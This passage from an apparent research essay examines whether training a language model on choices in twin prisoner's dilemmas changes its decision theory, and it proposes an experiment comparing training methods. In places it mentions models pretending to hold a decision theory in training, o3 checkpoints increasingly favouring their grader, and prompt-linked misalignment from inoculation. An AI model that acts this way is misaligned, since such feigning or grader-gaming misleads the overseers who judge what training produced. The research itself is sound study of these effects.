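Mallen and Shlegeris propose a framework that covers several of these possibilities in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They expect AI systems to have cognitive patterns that lead to behaviour which causes those patterns to be selected. Such a pattern could be a desire for reward, a collection of habits, or a long-term goal that gives the model a reason to perform well in training.

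The framework helps predict which behaviour survives training, but several motives may produce that behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that similar or identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. It also acknowledges that the framework leaves out how reflection changes a model's motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* does not treat reward-seeking as special among motives directed at being selected, and considers it far from certain that any such motives will arise.

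Mallen, in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, expects models that seek reward within an episode to act on CDT in new situations as well as in training, at least until they have thought about the matter at length. He agrees that behaving like a CDT agent in training doesn't show that a model will follow CDT elsewhere, since it could be pretending. But training would weaken any tendency to give up reward in one episode because doing so is evidence that the model's copies will do well in others. A reward-seeker also has no reason to hide that tendency in order to preserve it, because it doesn't care about reward after the current episode.

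A commenter replied that the result depends on how the trainer assigns reward, since rewarding each copy for the others' success would teach cooperation. The answer was that pooling rewards changes what a causal reasoner has reason to do, but not its decision theory. This is right about pooled rewards, because cooperating then raises the player's own reward. It doesn't cover an evolution strategy in which each candidate plays its own copies. The payoffs stay the same there, but a causal reward-seeker defects and scores 0, while a candidate that cooperates scores 1. Mallen's argument therefore applies to action-level credit, but not to every way of training a reward-seeker.

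### Learning a model and deciding with it

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the theory of learning agents, rejects the usual separation between learning how the world works and deciding what to do. Decision theorists normally start with a finished model of the world, such as a causal graph, and ask how an agent should use it. Kosoy argues that a model has meaning only together with a method for learning it.

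In her example, a learner faces Newcomb's problem many times and finds that taking one box earns more. Its learned model may then treat the choice as causing the money to be in the box. The learner can take one box by reasoning causally in this model, although an outside observer with a physical model would say that the choice did not cause the money to be there.

Kosoy's claim that any reinforcement learning algorithm will take one box in the repeated problem is too general. If the predictor responds to the policy and not to the sampled act, the value learners studied by Bell and colleagues can settle only on taking both boxes. In a later exchange, Kosoy says that a sufficiently patient learner will take one box if the predictor learns from past choices. She expects the same learner to take both boxes if the predictor analyses the agent's source code and ignores those choices.

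Her objection does raise another possibility that the freeze test has to account for. A frozen policy may take one box because it models that choice as filling the box, without representing a predictor at all. When a coin replaces the predictor, this policy may keep taking one box, as a habitual policy would. But it should change its choice if it can update its model in memory and the researcher shows it enough rounds in which its choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

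Kosoy finds counterfactual mugging harder to explain, because it is unclear how an agent could learn from observation that Omega responds to what the agent would have done. She suggests letting the agent make commitments in advance, so it could test this. Whole-policy selection avoids the difficulty, because it can favour paying even if no candidate learns why paying is worthwhile.

### Do trained choices carry over?

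The best evidence that training on choices can change a language model's wider views comes from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*. Training Kimi K2.6 to defect made it endorse CDT more often and changed its answers to other problems. On net, about 32% of its benchmark answers that had agreed only with EDT switched to agreeing only with CDT.

The size of the change varied by question. In one question, Kimi is told that most LessWrong users take one box, then asked whether it agrees more with EDT or CDT. The share of CDT answers rose from 11.8% to 25.4%, a smaller relative increase than on the open question about the correct theory. Kimi still chose EDT most of the time.

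It wasn't obvious in advance that views would change along with choices. Mallen notes that a reward-seeker may behave causally and still endorse EDT in a discussion if it expects reward for doing so. A commenter on the Kimi experiment suggests that views changed because fine-tuning may work somewhat like Bayesian updating over possible sets of weights. Training on defection would then favour weights that produce causal reasoning, and these would affect other answers too. Another commenter predicts similar changes from training on other problems, such as voting at a small cost. The experiment doesn't test either suggestion.

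The experiment also measured Kimi's answers more than its actions. It shows that Kimi's stated views changed on problems outside its training, but not what Kimi would do if its choices in those problems had consequences. For this reason, another commenter asked for a benchmark of how frontier models behave in actual decision environments.

### Training a model's character

Developers also train models to have a particular character, which might override what other training teaches. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* theorizes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. According to Anthropic, this character's traits are a key factor in how the AI system behaves.

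If this is right, a developer could try to give the Assistant a settled view of decision theory, and the Assistant might apply that view to problems that never came up in training. The Kimi experimenters think such training might easily override the effect they found, but they haven't tested this.

Anthropic itself doubts that the theory is complete. Later training might give a model goals that don't belong to the Assistant, and longer or more intensive training might make it less like a character. The o3 checkpoints fit this concern because they increasingly favoured the grader during reinforcement learning. But they had received no safety training, so they don't show whether character training would have prevented the change.

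Developers could instead try to stop the effect from spreading. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the behaviour the developer doesn't want elsewhere. In this case, the prompt might tell the model to treat its copy's choice as fixed for the exercise. Training may then link defection to the instruction, so the model defects less without it. Mallen reports that general instructions have worked well in reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, but that training on prepared answers needed quite specific instructions.

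Success on ordinary prompts could be misleading, though. A commenter describes a test in which a model learned bad behaviour only when a certain prompt was present. With that prompt, the model was more broadly misaligned than if it had been trained without one, and a random string worked about as well as a meaningful instruction. An inoculated model might similarly behave in two separate ways, strongly preferring CDT whenever something resembles the training prompt.

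### An experiment to separate the levels

To find out how much the optimizer matters beyond the behaviour it produces, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same twin prisoner's dilemma with different methods:

- a policy gradient with independently sampled copies, which should teach defection
- the same policy gradient with a shared random seed, which should teach cooperation
- the same policy gradient with a team reward, which should also teach cooperation
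- an evolution strategy in which each candidate plays its own copy, which should teach cooperation
- an evolution strategy in which each candidate plays the unchanged model, which should teach defection
- imitation of recorded choices without any reward, with one model copying cooperators and another copying defectors

The researchers would stop each run when the model made the intended choice 95% of the time. They would then freeze the weights and compare models that behave alike but were trained by different methods. If all the cooperating models also behave alike on new problems, their behaviour in training is enough to predict their later behaviour. If they differ, the training method has affected them in a way that their behaviour in training didn't show.

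The new problems should separate explanations that fit the original behaviour equally well:

| Held-out problem | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| The partner is a simple program that cooperates half the time | Whether the model cooperates only with copies, or with anyone |
| Cooperating pays more whatever the partner does | Whether a defecting model has a habit or responds to payoffs |
| Newcomb's problem, with and without a simulation | Whether one-boxing depends on the thought of being simulated |
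| Parfit's hitchhiker | Whether the model keeps a commitment after it has received the benefit |
| Abstract questions about decision theory | Whether its views changed along with its choices |

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once they reach town. In town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so EDT and CDT both recommend refusing, while an updateless traveller pays. A policy trained on this problem with an evolution strategy should learn to pay. Holding the problem out of training and using it only for evaluation would test whether training on cooperation produces a more general updateless disposition.

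The model trained with a team reward might also cooperate with the simple program, because its training rewarded raising the partner's payoff. There is less reason to expect this from a model trained with an evolution strategy, because cooperating improved its score only when its partner shared its weights. But both models played only with copies of themselves in training, so either might have learned to cooperate whoever the partner is.

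Language models may not believe a prompt's description of a predictor, so the researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues and further train two copies of each trained model on documents that describe the predictor in opposite ways. This changes the weights, so it isn't a strict freeze test, but it doesn't reward either choice. Comparing the two copies helps to separate the effect of the belief from the effect of training on text about predictors.

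Each method would need several independent runs, because the researchers would learn little about how much results vary between runs from a thousand answers by one trained model. They could then resume training, using the ordinary policy gradient for each cooperating model and the evolution strategy with its own copies for each defecting model. If models that started at the same rate of cooperation changed at different speeds, this would show that the first optimizer still mattered, even if the models had made the same choices before training resumed.
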